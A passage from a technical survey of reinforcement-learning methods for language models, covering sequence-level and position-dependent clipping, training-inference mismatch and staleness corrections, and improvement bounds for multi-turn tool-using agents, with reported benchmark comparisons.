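
### Ratios normalised by length

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the ratio should too. To control the noise, their method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

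s = (r_1 · r_2 · … · r_T)^{1/T}.

It gives every token in the response this weight and clips the response as a whole, with a range of only 0.9997 to 1.0004.

That narrow range allows a response's probability to change more when the response is longer. At 4,096 tokens, a response can become 5.1 times as likely or fall to 0.29 of its old probability before s leaves the range. At 20,000 tokens, it can become about 3,000 times as likely.

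The geometric mean also removes most of the correction that the full ratio provides. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that two responses of different lengths get the same weight if their average log-ratios are equal. With an average log-ratio of 0.001, GSPO gives both a 100-token and a 4,000-token response a weight of 1.001, although their full ratios are 1.1 and 55.

GSPO is therefore better understood as a rule for filtering responses than as a correction for drift. Inside the clipping range, the weight differs from 1 by at most 0.04 percent, so it can hardly affect the gradient. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* tested this on mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter model by removing the weights from a GSPO-style method but keeping the clipping. The training curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped.

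The filter seems to work. Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, making four updates per batch. GSPO reached higher training accuracy and better results on mathematics and programming benchmarks for the same compute, although it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. GSPO trained it normally without the extra procedure that GRPO needed.

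*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (TAPO), by Cai and colleagues, takes the geometric mean of the partial product used in CTPO, so token t gets the weight (r_1 · … · r_t)^{1/t}. If log-ratios are independent and normally distributed, the variance of the product grows exponentially with t, while the variance of the geometric mean falls roughly as 1/t. TAPO narrows the clipping range along the response, from 0.8–1.2 at the first token to GSPO's range at the last.

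CTPO and TAPO use nearly the same clipping schedule, since a limit of √t on the logarithm of the product is a limit of 1/√t on the logarithm of the geometric mean. They differ in the weights:

| Method | Weight on token t | Correction for changed earlier text | Noise as responses lengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | r_t | None | Stable |
| Full-sequence ratio | r_1 · … · r_T | Exact | Grows exponentially |
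| CTPO | r_1 · … · r_t | Exact | Grows exponentially, but less |
| GSPO | (r_1 · … · r_T)^{1/T} | Slight | Shrinks |
| TAPO | (r_1 · … · r_t)^{1/t} | Slight at later tokens | Shrinks |

Cai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with eight updates per batch and responses of up to 20,000 tokens. TAPO averaged 41.0 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.7 for GRPO, 35.1 for GSPO and 39.0 for DPPO. On programming, TAPO scored 58.6 percent and the other three scored between 52.4 and 53.8. TAPO led RIPO, which limits each token separately, by 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.4 in programming, so TAPO's accounting for earlier text may contribute little of its gain.

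In their ablations, training with the raw product was very unstable, and discarding extreme ratios did not prevent collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained successfully with the raw product, but on much shorter responses and with limits designed for it.

### Stricter limits for early tokens

Another approach keeps token-level updates but uses the bound to decide how much each token may change. In Qi and colleagues' identity, the error from token t depends on the T − t tokens that follow it. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that early changes need stricter limits. Their method, CPPO, adds two constraints to DPPO. The limit on a token's TV loosens gradually along the response, and it tightens if the preceding tokens have already diverged too much on average.

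They prove a penalty of 2ξT(T − 1) · δ · δ_b/w_min. Here δ is the TV threshold for the first token, δ_b limits the average TV over any opening stretch, and w_min sets how far the limit loosens. With values from their experiments (δ = 0.15, δ_b = 0.015 and w_min = 0.8), the new penalty is one eighth of the penalty for a uniform threshold of 0.15. For responses of 8,000 tokens, the new penalty is still roughly 360,000.

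The results are better than that number suggests. Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on three years of AIME, in percent. TRM-Max is the version of Trust Region Masking that discards a response if any token's KL is too high:

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
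| TRM-Max | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

DPPO and CPPO used the same divergence estimate and base threshold, so the comparison isolates the new constraints fairly well. Randomly reassigning the position-dependent limits to other tokens made the results worse, which suggests their order matters. But each score is the highest that a method reached on the reported exams over the course of training, which favours methods with noisier scores. TRM-Max, the only method in the table that tests the largest token-level KL, did worse than GRPO on two of the four models.

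CPPO follows the bound only loosely. The bound's weight on a token falls almost to zero by the end of the response, but CPPO's limit loosens by only a quarter, from 0.15 to about 0.19. TAPO's clipping range changes in the opposite direction, from wide to narrow. The results do not contradict each other, because one limit applies to a single token and the other to the average over all the text so far. Still, if opposite schedules both improve training, the improvement bound is probably not the main reason either one works.

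### How large is the error in practice?

An update can still improve the policy when the penalty is above 1, because the bounds give sufficient conditions for improvement, not necessary ones. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes this about its own theorem. Long training runs that raise the success rate are examples of improvement without a guarantee.

There is also good reason to expect errors smaller than the bounds. The bounds allow an advantage as large as 1 at every position, but only a few tokens in a response can have one that large. Under the old policy, advantages are successive changes in the chance of success, so they are uncorrelated, and the expected sum of their squares equals the variance of the reward. That variance is at most 0.25 for a 0-or-1 reward, so the root-mean-square advantage over 4,096 tokens is at most about 0.008. This does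 not prove a better bound, because the new policy may favour the rare texts where the advantages are large.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) defends the token-level objective on similar grounds, as a first-order approximation that holds while the two policies remain close. It recommends reducing both staleness and the mismatch between training and generation software, but its argument does not establish how close the policies must be.

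This literature seems to contain no direct measurements of the surrogate's error on language models. The nearest evidence comes from *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward and used gradients to predict how an expert's score would change. The predictions were usually too optimistic, and most were positive even while the expert's score was falling. At one sudden drop, the method predicted a much smaller decrease than occurred. The paper suggests that rewards can collapse abruptly when a model becomes incoherent or starts to hallucinate, which a linear prediction would miss. This estimate differs from the PPO or GRPO surrogate, so the size of its errors does not carry over, but the results are a reason not to assume that first-order errors are small or evenly balanced between gains and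 losses.

In principle, the surrogate itself is simple to test: compute its predicted gain on the old responses, then sample fresh responses from both policies and compare their success rates. In practice, this would take a very large number of samples. With 4,096 fresh responses from each policy and a success rate near 0.5, the difference has a standard error of about 0.011. The first GRPO run raised accuracy on MATH by only 0.049 over its whole length, so the gain from a typical single update would be far too small to detect with that many samples.

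## What happens when the policy that wrote the data is not the policy being updated?

The argument for repeated improvement requires each update to start from the sampling policy, where every probability ratio is 1 and the surrogate has the same gradient as the expected reward. Language-model training rarely starts there because of staleness and the training-inference mismatch, and some ratios are far from 1 before the update begins.

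### Where the gap comes from

Rounding error causes part of the gap. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Programs such as vLLM, used for generation, and PyTorch's FSDP, used for training, add the same numbers in a different order and therefore produce different token probabilities. Generation software may also store intermediate results in 8 bits where training software uses 16 or 32, as Li and colleagues describe.

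In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding error can cause a large change in a token's probability. For each token, a router scores many blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model uses. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw token scores that training and inference software produced from identical parameters. In an ordinary model, all the differences were close to zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also tiny, but a few were very large. Large differences were more common when the two programs chose different experts at more layers.

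Staleness adds to the gap, and would make the policies differ even if both programs computed probabilities identically.

A third probability separates staleness from the software differences. Let q be the probability that the generation software gave a sampled token, p_before the training software's probability with the same parameters, and p_now its probability with the current parameters. Then

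π_θ / π_old = (p_now / p_before) · (p_before / q).

The factor p_before / q is the training-inference mismatch, and p_now / p_before measures how far training has moved the policy since it generated the token.

### Why PPO lets a ratio of 900 through

Suppose the generation software writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.001, while the training software gives the same token 0.9. The ratio of the training probability to the generation probability is 900. Li and colleagues attribute gaps of this size to changes of expert, but their example swaps the two probabilities, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.

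Consider a token whose probability ratio is 900 when PPO's upper clipping limit is 1.2. If the token's advantage is +1, PPO takes the smaller of 900 and 1.2. The result, 1.2, is a constant, so the token has no gradient. If the advantage is −1, PPO takes the smaller of −900 and −1.2. The result, −900, still depends on the ratio, so the token keeps its gradient at 900 times the normal weight. PPO keeps such gradients to reverse harmful updates, but here no update raised the token's probability.

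The gradient pushes the token's raw score down with a strength of 900 × (1 − 0.9) = 90, compared with at most 1 for a token with a ratio of 1. The weight is correct on average, because the generation software writes this token only once in 1,000 visits to the state. But each update uses a single batch, and one such token can dominate it. The training framework verl therefore has a second limit for negative advantages, which *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) sets at a ratio of 3.

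### Improving on a policy that is already out of date

The theorem guarantees improvement over the policy that generated the data. If that policy is several updates old, the new policy can outperform it and still be worse than the policy being updated.

In the two-token task, suppose the sampling policy gets each token right half the time, but the current policy already gets the first right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. Its success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The next update raises the first probability to 0.915 and lowers the second to 0.49, so the success rate falls to 0.448. But the surrogate computed from the old responses rises by 0.5 × 0.015 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025. It gives the second token too little weight because the old policy got the first token right only half the time, while the current policy does so 90 percent of the time. A smaller step in the same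 direction would also raise the surrogate and lower the success rate.

*Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer et al., 2026) derives a general lower bound on improvement that separates the lag present before an update from the lag the update adds. If the bound uses the sampling policy's advantages, the existing lag makes it negative even when the policy does not change. Using the current policy's advantages removes this fixed penalty. The remaining penalty is proportional to the average TV between the sampling and new policies, multiplied by the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. With fresh data, both factors shrink with the step, so the penalty is quadratic in the step size. With stale data, the TV is already positive before the update, so halving a small step roughly halves both the penalty and the gain. If the data are too old, no step is small enough for the bound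 to guarantee improvement.

GRPO does not have the current policy's advantages either, because each response's score reflects how the old policy finished it.

### Which updates cause collapse

Qi and colleagues tested DPPO's stability on 1,460 problems from MATH. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already solve every problem at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100 percent accuracy on the training set.

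These runs needed a trust region even though learning rates for language models are often around one in a million. Two methods that weighted tokens by their ratios but never blocked an update saw the training-inference mismatch grow and then collapsed. Both versions of DPPO, which block a token's update once its probability has moved too far, kept the mismatch low and reached almost perfect accuracy.

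The trust region also had to be measured from the probabilities recorded when the data was generated. Many systems instead use old probabilities recomputed with the training software. Suppose q, the recorded probability, is 0.50, the recomputed p_before is 0.40, and p_now is 0.36. The ratio is 0.72 when measured from q, so clipping at 0.8 stops any further decrease. It is 0.9 when measured from p_before, so the decrease continues. MiniRL, a PPO variant that uses recomputed probabilities, collapsed. DPPO also collapsed when Qi and colleagues switched it to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else. Using the recorded probabilities also avoids a computation that they estimate takes about a quarter of the training compute.

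To find the harmful updates, Qi and colleagues started with an unrestrained method and blocked as few updates as possible. They prevented collapse by blocking only updates on tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from the generation software's value. These made up at most 0.5 percent of updates. Training still collapsed with a threshold of 0.8, or with a threshold of 0.5 measured from recomputed probabilities. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalising a token to which the model gives high probability damages what the model has learned.

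Because they changed the training rule instead of only looking for correlations, this is good evidence that these updates cause the collapse, at least in this small model. It does not show that ordinary clipping is too lenient. A fall of 0.5 in a token's probability always brings the ratio to 0.5 or lower, so clipping at 0.8 would also block these updates, provided the ratio uses the recorded probabilities. The larger runs are better evidence against clipping, because GRPO used the recorded probabilities there and still collapsed on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on which DPPO stayed stable.

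### Does the gap grow during training?

The October 2026 study by Li, Zhou and Lan measured the two factors separately. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In some runs the generation software used 8-bit numbers, and in others it used the usual 16-bit format but kept the initial parameters throughout.

In runs with 8-bit generation alone, the numerical error in log-probability stayed near 0.02 per token throughout. In runs with stale parameters alone, it was below 0.001, but the difference due to training grew by two orders of magnitude. When both problems were present, the numerical error was the same size as with 8-bit generation alone.

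Staleness can compound because each update moves the trained policy further from the one generating the data. This biases the next update, and the bias can widen the gap further.

Truncated importance sampling and score centering address different effects of the gap between the sampling policy and the trained policy. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the sampling policy, capped here at 2. When another policy chooses the tokens, the average of ∇ log π_θ in a state is no longer zero, so a constant positive advantage pulls the trained policy towards the sampling policy and a negative one pushes it away. Score centering subtracts this average to counter this effect.

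The table gives results for the smaller model after 40 steps. "Deviation" is the KL from a model trained on fresh, accurately sampled data, divided by the KL between two such models from separate runs. The accuracy of those models rose from 8.2 to 46.5 percent.

| Correction | 8-bit: deviation | 8-bit: accuracy | Stale: deviation | Stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
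| Truncated importance sampling | 0.7 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.8 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.1 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Either correction almost eliminates the harm from 8-bit generation, while neither fully copes with a sampling policy that is 40 updates old.

Qi and colleagues' runs seem to contradict the finding of a fixed numerical error, since their mismatch grew until training collapsed. One possible reason is that Li, Zhou and Lan kept their runs short to take measurements before any collapse. Another follows from an identity that Yu and colleagues prove:

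p_before / q − 1 = (1 − p_before)(e^ε − 1),

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If e^ε is 2, the ratio is 1.01 for a token with probability 0.99 but 1.9 for one with probability 0.1. A policy that starts writing less likely tokens can therefore show a growing mismatch even if the rounding is no worse than before. Nobody has yet repeated the October measurements on mixture-of-experts models, where numerical errors are least likely to stay small.

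### Dropping whole responses

Trust Region Masking, the method of Li and colleagues, discards every response in which KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) exceeds a threshold δ at any token. The generation software saves its raw scores for the whole vocabulary, and the training software computes its own on the same text. The algorithm uses both sets of scores to calculate the exact KL at every token. A discarded response contributes nothing to the gradient, but the algorithm still divides by the original batch size, so the remaining responses do not gain weight. In the example with a ratio of 900, the KL is at least 2.29, far above the threshold of 0.05 that Li and colleagues used in their experiments.

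Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using vLLM for generation and FSDP for training. PPO clipping scored lower on AIME 2025 than token-level importance sampling without clipping, and had a larger gap between vLLM and FSDP. This may be because clipping removes tokens with very high ratios when their advantages are positive but keeps them when their advantages are negative. Training was stable with Trust Region Masking at δ = 0.05 and with a version that limits the average KL in a response to 0.001. When they doubled the limits to 0.1 and 0.002, each failed alone but the two worked together. Trust Region Masking did less well in Mao and colleagues' comparison.

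Masking whole responses has only a weak link to the theorem, as Li and colleagues concede. They object to masking single tokens because it leaves the two policies as far apart as before, but the same is true of masking responses. The theorem requires the KL between the policies to be below δ after every text they could reach. If this condition holds, no responses are masked, which confirms that none needed to be. If it does not, the bound fails and masking cannot restore it. Li and colleagues therefore describe masking as a test of the condition and a way to keep extreme ratios out of the gradient.

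This test can only disprove the condition, because accepting every response in a batch does not show that the condition holds for texts outside it. A single rejected response shows that the condition fails, even if the batch meets the recommended minimum of keeping 70 percent of responses.

Masking also rejects long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, the algorithm rejects about 10 percent of 1,000-token responses and 63 percent of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

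### Other remedies

The remedies differ in which part of the gap they address, and so in what they do to the token with a ratio of 900 and a negative advantage:

| Remedy | What it changes | Helps with staleness? | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling, cap 2 | The token's weight | Partly | Weight falls to 2 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | The token's weight | No | Weight falls to 1.23 |
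| Routing replay | The experts used in training | No | Prevents the ratio if routing caused it |
| More consistent numerics | Rounding | No | Makes such a ratio less likely |
| Staleness-adaptive trust region | The clipping range | Yes | None |

The evidence on truncated importance sampling conflicts. In Qi and colleagues' tests on MATH, truncation made both the unrestrained method and MiniRL collapse sooner. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, truncating the ratio at 2 beat no correction by less than one percentage point on all three models, and it beat the exact ratio on two of them. Li, Zhou and Lan found that truncation worked well with 8-bit generation.

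Qi and colleagues suspect that truncation does harm by weakening the gradients of unlikely tokens, whose ratios vary most. An ablation by Yu and colleagues supports this and suggests that which tokens a method truncates matters more than how many. Lowering the fixed cap to 1.13 truncated 4.3 percent of tokens and cut average accuracy to 8.9 percent, compared with 28.9 percent for the untrained model. Yu and colleagues' own method truncated almost as many tokens, 3.8 percent, and reached 34.8 percent accuracy.

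That method, calibrated importance sampling, was published in September 2026. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of the log-odds error ε hardly depends on how likely the token is. They therefore cap e^ε at the same value for nearly all tokens, which by their identity caps the ratio at

1 + λ(1 − p_before), with λ = 2.3.

The cap is 3.07 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.023 for one with probability 0.99. It stops tightening for tokens with probabilities above 0.995, because a tighter cap would be triggered by rounding errors in the stored probabilities.

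The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks for three mixture-of-experts models, each trained on GSM8K with three random seeds. IcePop discards tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, and FP16 is a more precise 16-bit number format than the usual one.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
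| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Calibrated importance sampling came first on every model, but its lead over IcePop was only 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the standard deviation between seeds was often above 0.5.

Yu and colleagues leave small ratios unchanged. When they also raised ratios below about one half to that value, average accuracy fell from 34.8 to 6.0 percent. A ratio is small when the trained policy gives a token far less probability than the generation software did. Raising it strengthens the updates that caused collapse in the MATH runs, so the drop in accuracy fits Qi and colleagues' result.

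### Making the two programs agree

Some developers also reduce the mismatch at its source, by using generation software whose rounding does not depend on how it groups requests or by running both programs in FP16. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, FP16 raised average accuracy by at most 0.3 points, probably because better precision does not guarantee that both programs use the same experts. Qi and colleagues say that exact agreement often requires particular software or model designs, and that systems using low precision for speed have to tolerate some mismatch.

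Routing replay records which experts the generation software used for each token and makes the training software use the same ones. *Stale but Stable* tested it on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, copying new parameters to the generation software every step or every eight steps. When GRPO was used and parameters were copied every step, replay cut the average log-probability difference at the end of training from 0.0103 to 0.0058. When they were copied every eight steps, the difference was 0.0218 with replay and 0.0110 without, but these two figures are hard to compare because the run without replay collapsed. Replay may work less well on stale data because it makes the new parameters use experts that the old parameters chose.

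In Qi and colleagues' experiments, DPPO without replay beat the other methods with replay, and adding replay improved DPPO further. Replay therefore seems useful but not essential.

### Handling staleness

*Stale but Stable* introduced the staleness-adaptive trust region in July 2026. It tightens clipping for the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. The method ranks the tokens in a batch by |log r_t| and leaves the clipping limits unchanged for the lower 90 percent. For the rest, it multiplies the clipping distance by 1/(1 + (|log r_t|/c)²), where c is the value at the 90th percentile. If c is 0.05 and a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.1, the upper limit falls from 1.2 to 1.043, so the token contributes no gradient. The method never blocks an update that brings a ratio back towards 1.

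The scores are accuracies on AIME 2024, in percent, at each run's best checkpoint:

| Method | New parameters every step | Every eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.3 | 30.2, then collapse |
| GSPO | 32.3 | 31.5, then collapse |
| DPPO | 34.0 | 32.7 |
| GSPO with replay | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| Adaptive GSPO | 34.2 | 32.7 |
| Adaptive GSPO with replay | 35.8 | 34.8 |

The adaptive runs did not collapse, which is the more important result. Their lead in accuracy is less certain, because the 1.7-point gain over GSPO with replay at the longer interval is four more correct answers out of 240 (the exam has 30 questions, and the model answered each eight times).

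A more direct remedy is to update the generation software before the data become too old. Li, Zhou and Lan decide when to do so from the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average squared ratio. It equals 1 if every ratio is 1, and falls as a few tokens dominate. In their stale runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, truncated importance sampling stayed close to on-policy training until the effective sample size fell below one half, at step 11. By step 30 it deviated from on-policy training by 152 times the normal variation between runs.

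By step 11, KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) had reached about 0.15 per token, about 1,500 times the level at which the bounds already fail to guarantee any improvement for 4,096-token responses. Importance sampling therefore kept working at a divergence far larger than the bounds could justify, though these responses had at most 377 tokens.

The method clips the ratio p_now / p_before, uses score centering to handle the numerical error, and copies the current parameters to the generation software whenever the effective sample size drops below one half. With one copy in each 40-step run, accuracy reached 51.9 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for on-policy training. Without the copy, two of three runs ended below the model's starting accuracy of 33.4 percent.

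The usual monitoring would have missed those two failures, because the KL between the failed models and on-policy ones still looked normal on text from the old policy. In the models' own responses, about 90 percent of the KL from the initial model came from tokens that the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. Corrections that act on sampled tokens cannot stop such a shift, because the old policy almost never generates the text where it happens.

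## What changes when the model acts over many turns with tools?

An agent's episode alternates between text that the model writes and output that its tools return. Let h_k be the whole context at the start of turn k, a_k the text the model writes in that turn and o_k the tool output that follows. An episode of K turns has the probability

p(x) · π(a_1 | h_1) · P(o_1 | h_1, a_1) · π(a_2 | h_2) · … · π(a_K | h_K),

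where P gives the probability of each tool output. If we divide this probability under the new policy by the same probability under the old one, p(x) and every factor P cancel. Only the ratios of model-written tokens remain, so nobody needs to know how likely a tool was to return a given page or error message. This is the formal reason for leaving tool output out of the training loss.

### The lemma with tool output

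*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proves the performance difference lemma for this setting, with whole turns as actions:

J(π_θ) − J(π_old) = E_{π_θ} [ Σ_k A_old(h_k, a_k) ].

The lemma has the same form as before, but its proof needs one more step. In plain text, the chance of success changes only when the model writes a token, but with tools it also changes when the tool's output arrives. Suppose a search returns a useful page with probability 0.8, and the old policy's chance of success is 0.7 after a useful page and 0.2 after a useless one. Its chance of success just after sending the query is then 0.6. A useful page raises this by 0.1 and a useless one lowers it by 0.4, so the average change, weighted by probability, is zero. This holds whichever policy wrote the query, because the search engine returns a useful page for that query with the same probability.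 The changes due to tool output therefore drop out of the lemma.

The tool's response probabilities no longer drop out if the tool's behaviour changes. If the search engine starts returning a useful page only half the time, the chance of success after the query falls to 0.45. The lemma then needs an extra term, here −0.15, which stays the same however small the policy update is.

Several common situations cause this:

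- A live website can change between one batch and the next. Training on a stored copy avoids the problem.
- A new version of a tool invalidates the comparison between policies tested before and after the switch. The guarantee applies again once all the data come from the new version.
- Rollouts that share a database or a rate-limited service affect one another's results. Updating the policy then changes the environment too, and fresh data do not solve this. Each rollout needs its own copy.
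- A time limit makes results depend on how busy the machines are, which the model's context does not show.

Time limits can also affect which episodes enter the training data. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal. They started 560 episodes at a time and kept the first 512 to finish. They acknowledge that this causes a mild bias against the longest episodes. Probability ratios cannot correct this bias because they do not include the chance that the system discards an episode.

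The environment also includes the harness, the program that builds the model's prompts and runs its tools. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness's internal state as part of the environment's hidden state. The cancellation still works if the harness follows fixed rules and the trainer uses the exact prompts that the model saw. But changing the harness changes the environment. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules for running code in 768 responses to mathematics problems. When the harness ran every code block immediately, unexpected output interrupted 4.98 percent of responses and led to wrong answers. When the model chose when to run its code, this happened in 0.68 percent of responses.

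### Small changes with large effects

One changed token in a command can alter everything an agent observes afterwards. For example, a coding agent trying to delete its build folder may delete the source code instead if one token in the path is wrong.

The worst-case bound already allows for this, because its proof treats two runs as unrelated once they take different actions. Tools also add nothing to the TV between the two policies' episodes beyond what the model's choices cause, because the same command has the same output distribution under both policies.

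KL averaged over tokens can be tiny even when an update greatly changes the probability of one important token. Suppose an update lowers the probability of the correct path from 0.9 to 0.6 and changes nothing else in a 4,000-token episode. KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) is 0.23 at that token, but the average over the episode is only 0.00006. If the task succeeds exactly when the path is correct, the success rate falls by 0.3. The same average KL spread over punctuation might do no harm. The total KL is more informative here, because by Pinsker's inequality a total of 0.23 means the success rate can change by at most 0.34.

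*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collapse that began with tokens of this kind, during PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Shortly before step 250, the probability ratios of formatting tokens began to vary widely. The model then broke the required output format more and more often, the share of valid tool calls fell sharply, and the gradient became extremely large. The order of events fits the explanation, but it comes from a single run.

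### Policies that change after training

Developers often prune a trained model or store its weights in fewer bits, which also changes its policy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for WebShop, a simulated shop with up to 15 steps per task, and ALFWorld, a text-based household with up to 50. Removing 20 percent of the channels in the model's feed-forward layers cut the success rate from 57.0 to 2.3 percent on WebShop and from 87.6 to 41.7 percent on ALFWorld.

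A fall of 54.7 percentage points requires a TV of at least 0.547 between the two policies' episodes, so it does not show that a tiny change in the policy is enough to ruin an agent. Over 15 steps, though, that minimum averages only about 0.036 per step.

Wang and colleagues extend the TRPO bound to such perturbations. For each random perturbation, they compare the perturbed policy before an update with the policy after it under the same perturbation. Let m be the average surrogate gain minus the average TRPO penalty, and let v be the variance of the true gain across perturbations. They prove that the gain is at least zero with probability 1 − β if

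m ≥ √( v(1 − β)/β ).

For 95 percent confidence, m must be at least 4.4 standard deviations. m includes TRPO's penalty, which has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, so this condition is even harder to meet than the original one.

A second theorem shows that a policy can stay robust through repeated updates of this kind, but not that the updates make it robust. The theorem is stated as a result that such updates lead to robust policies, but its assumption about the initial policy already implies that this policy is robust by the paper's own definition.

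Their algorithm, SPrPO, adds random noise to the feed-forward channels during training, with less noise in the channels to which the surrogate is most sensitive. The table gives success rates on WebShop, in percent, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | Unchanged model | 20% of channels removed | 40% of feed-forward weights removed | 6-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.0 | 2.3 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
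| Equal noise in all channels | 50.6 | 0.3 | 34.3 | 39.8 |
| SPrPO | 60.0 | 12.4 | 50.2 | 55.7 |

Equal noise made the model less robust, so the way SPrPO distributes the noise, which the theory suggested, seems to matter. The damage also depends on the task, since 6-bit weights lowered the standard model's success on ALFWorld only from 87.6 to 87.0 percent.

### Treating a turn as one action

A tool responds only to a complete command, so it is natural to treat each turn as one action. An episode then has perhaps 50 decisions instead of 4,000, which looks promising because the penalty grows with the square of the horizon. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proves that, for K turns,

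J(π_θ) − J(π_old) ≥ L_turn(π_θ) − 2A_max K(K − 1)α_turn².

Here L_turn is the surrogate that treats each whole turn as one action, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any turn. α_turn is the largest TV distance, over all possible histories, between the two policies' distributions over the next complete turn.

A turn's divergence is larger than a single token's. For example, suppose an agent takes 50 turns of 80 tokens each, with KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) at most 0.0001 at every token and rewards between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV at each token is at most 0.0071. Summing over 80 tokens limits α_turn to 0.57, which gives a penalty of 1,568. Treating all 4,000 tokens as separate decisions gives 1,600, so the larger divergence cancels almost all the benefit of having fewer decisions.

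The paper gets a smaller penalty by adding up the KLs within a turn before converting to TV. The KL per turn is then at most 0.008, α_turn is at most 0.063 and the penalty is 19.6. This improvement comes from the chain rule for KL, which also helps when tokens are the actions:

| Decisions | How the bound adds up divergence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | TV throughout | 1,600 |
| 50 turns | TV throughout | 1,568 |
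| 4,000 tokens | KL for the drift in earlier text (Pinsker-Marginal) | 34 |
| 50 turns | KL within turns, TV across turns | 19.6 |
| 50 turns | KL within and across turns | 3.7 |

The penalty in the last row comes from applying the chain rule once more in the paper's proof. Even this penalty exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. The KL over the whole episode is at most 0.4, so by Pinsker's inequality alone, the success rate can change by at most 0.45.

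According to the paper, token-level surrogates also carry an extra penalty, because changes early in a turn affect which later tokens the model reaches. In the example, this adds 31.6, for a total of 51. But the Pinsker-Marginal bound covers the same token-level surrogate with a penalty of 34, so the extra penalty depends partly on the method of proof and does not show that token-level surrogates are less accurate by that amount.

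A better argument for turn-level ratios is that they have low variance. If the ratios of different tokens are independent, their product has a variance of about 0.016 over 80 tokens in this example, compared with 1.2 over all 4,000. A turn-level ratio can therefore correct for drift within the turn while adding little variance, but it does not correct for the change in the probability of reaching that turn.

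### Errors in the critic

The bound assumes exact advantages, but MPO, the method in the paper, estimates them with a critic. For each turn, it takes the change in the critic's prediction and adds the changes from later turns, multiplied by a further factor λ for every turn of delay. At the last turn, the actual reward replaces the next prediction. If the critic's prediction at the start of any turn is off by at most ε_B, the guarantee loses another

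2K · α_turn · ε_B · (1 − λ^{K−1}).

With ε_B = 0.1 and the paper's setting of λ = 0.8, this term comes to 0.63 in the example. As with other errors in the advantages, smaller steps may not help. Setting λ = 1 removes the term, because the estimate then depends on the final reward rather than on later predictions, but it also makes the estimate noisier.

The critic's errors in the middle of a turn do not affect this estimate, but they can distort a token-level one. The paper gives an example of a four-token turn in which the first token determines whether the reward is 0.55 or 0.45. The critic is exact at the start and end of the turn, but in between it predicts 0.35 after the better token and 0.65 after the worse one. A token-level estimate with a factor of 0.8 per token then favours the worse token, however small the update.

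### Experiments with turn-level ratios

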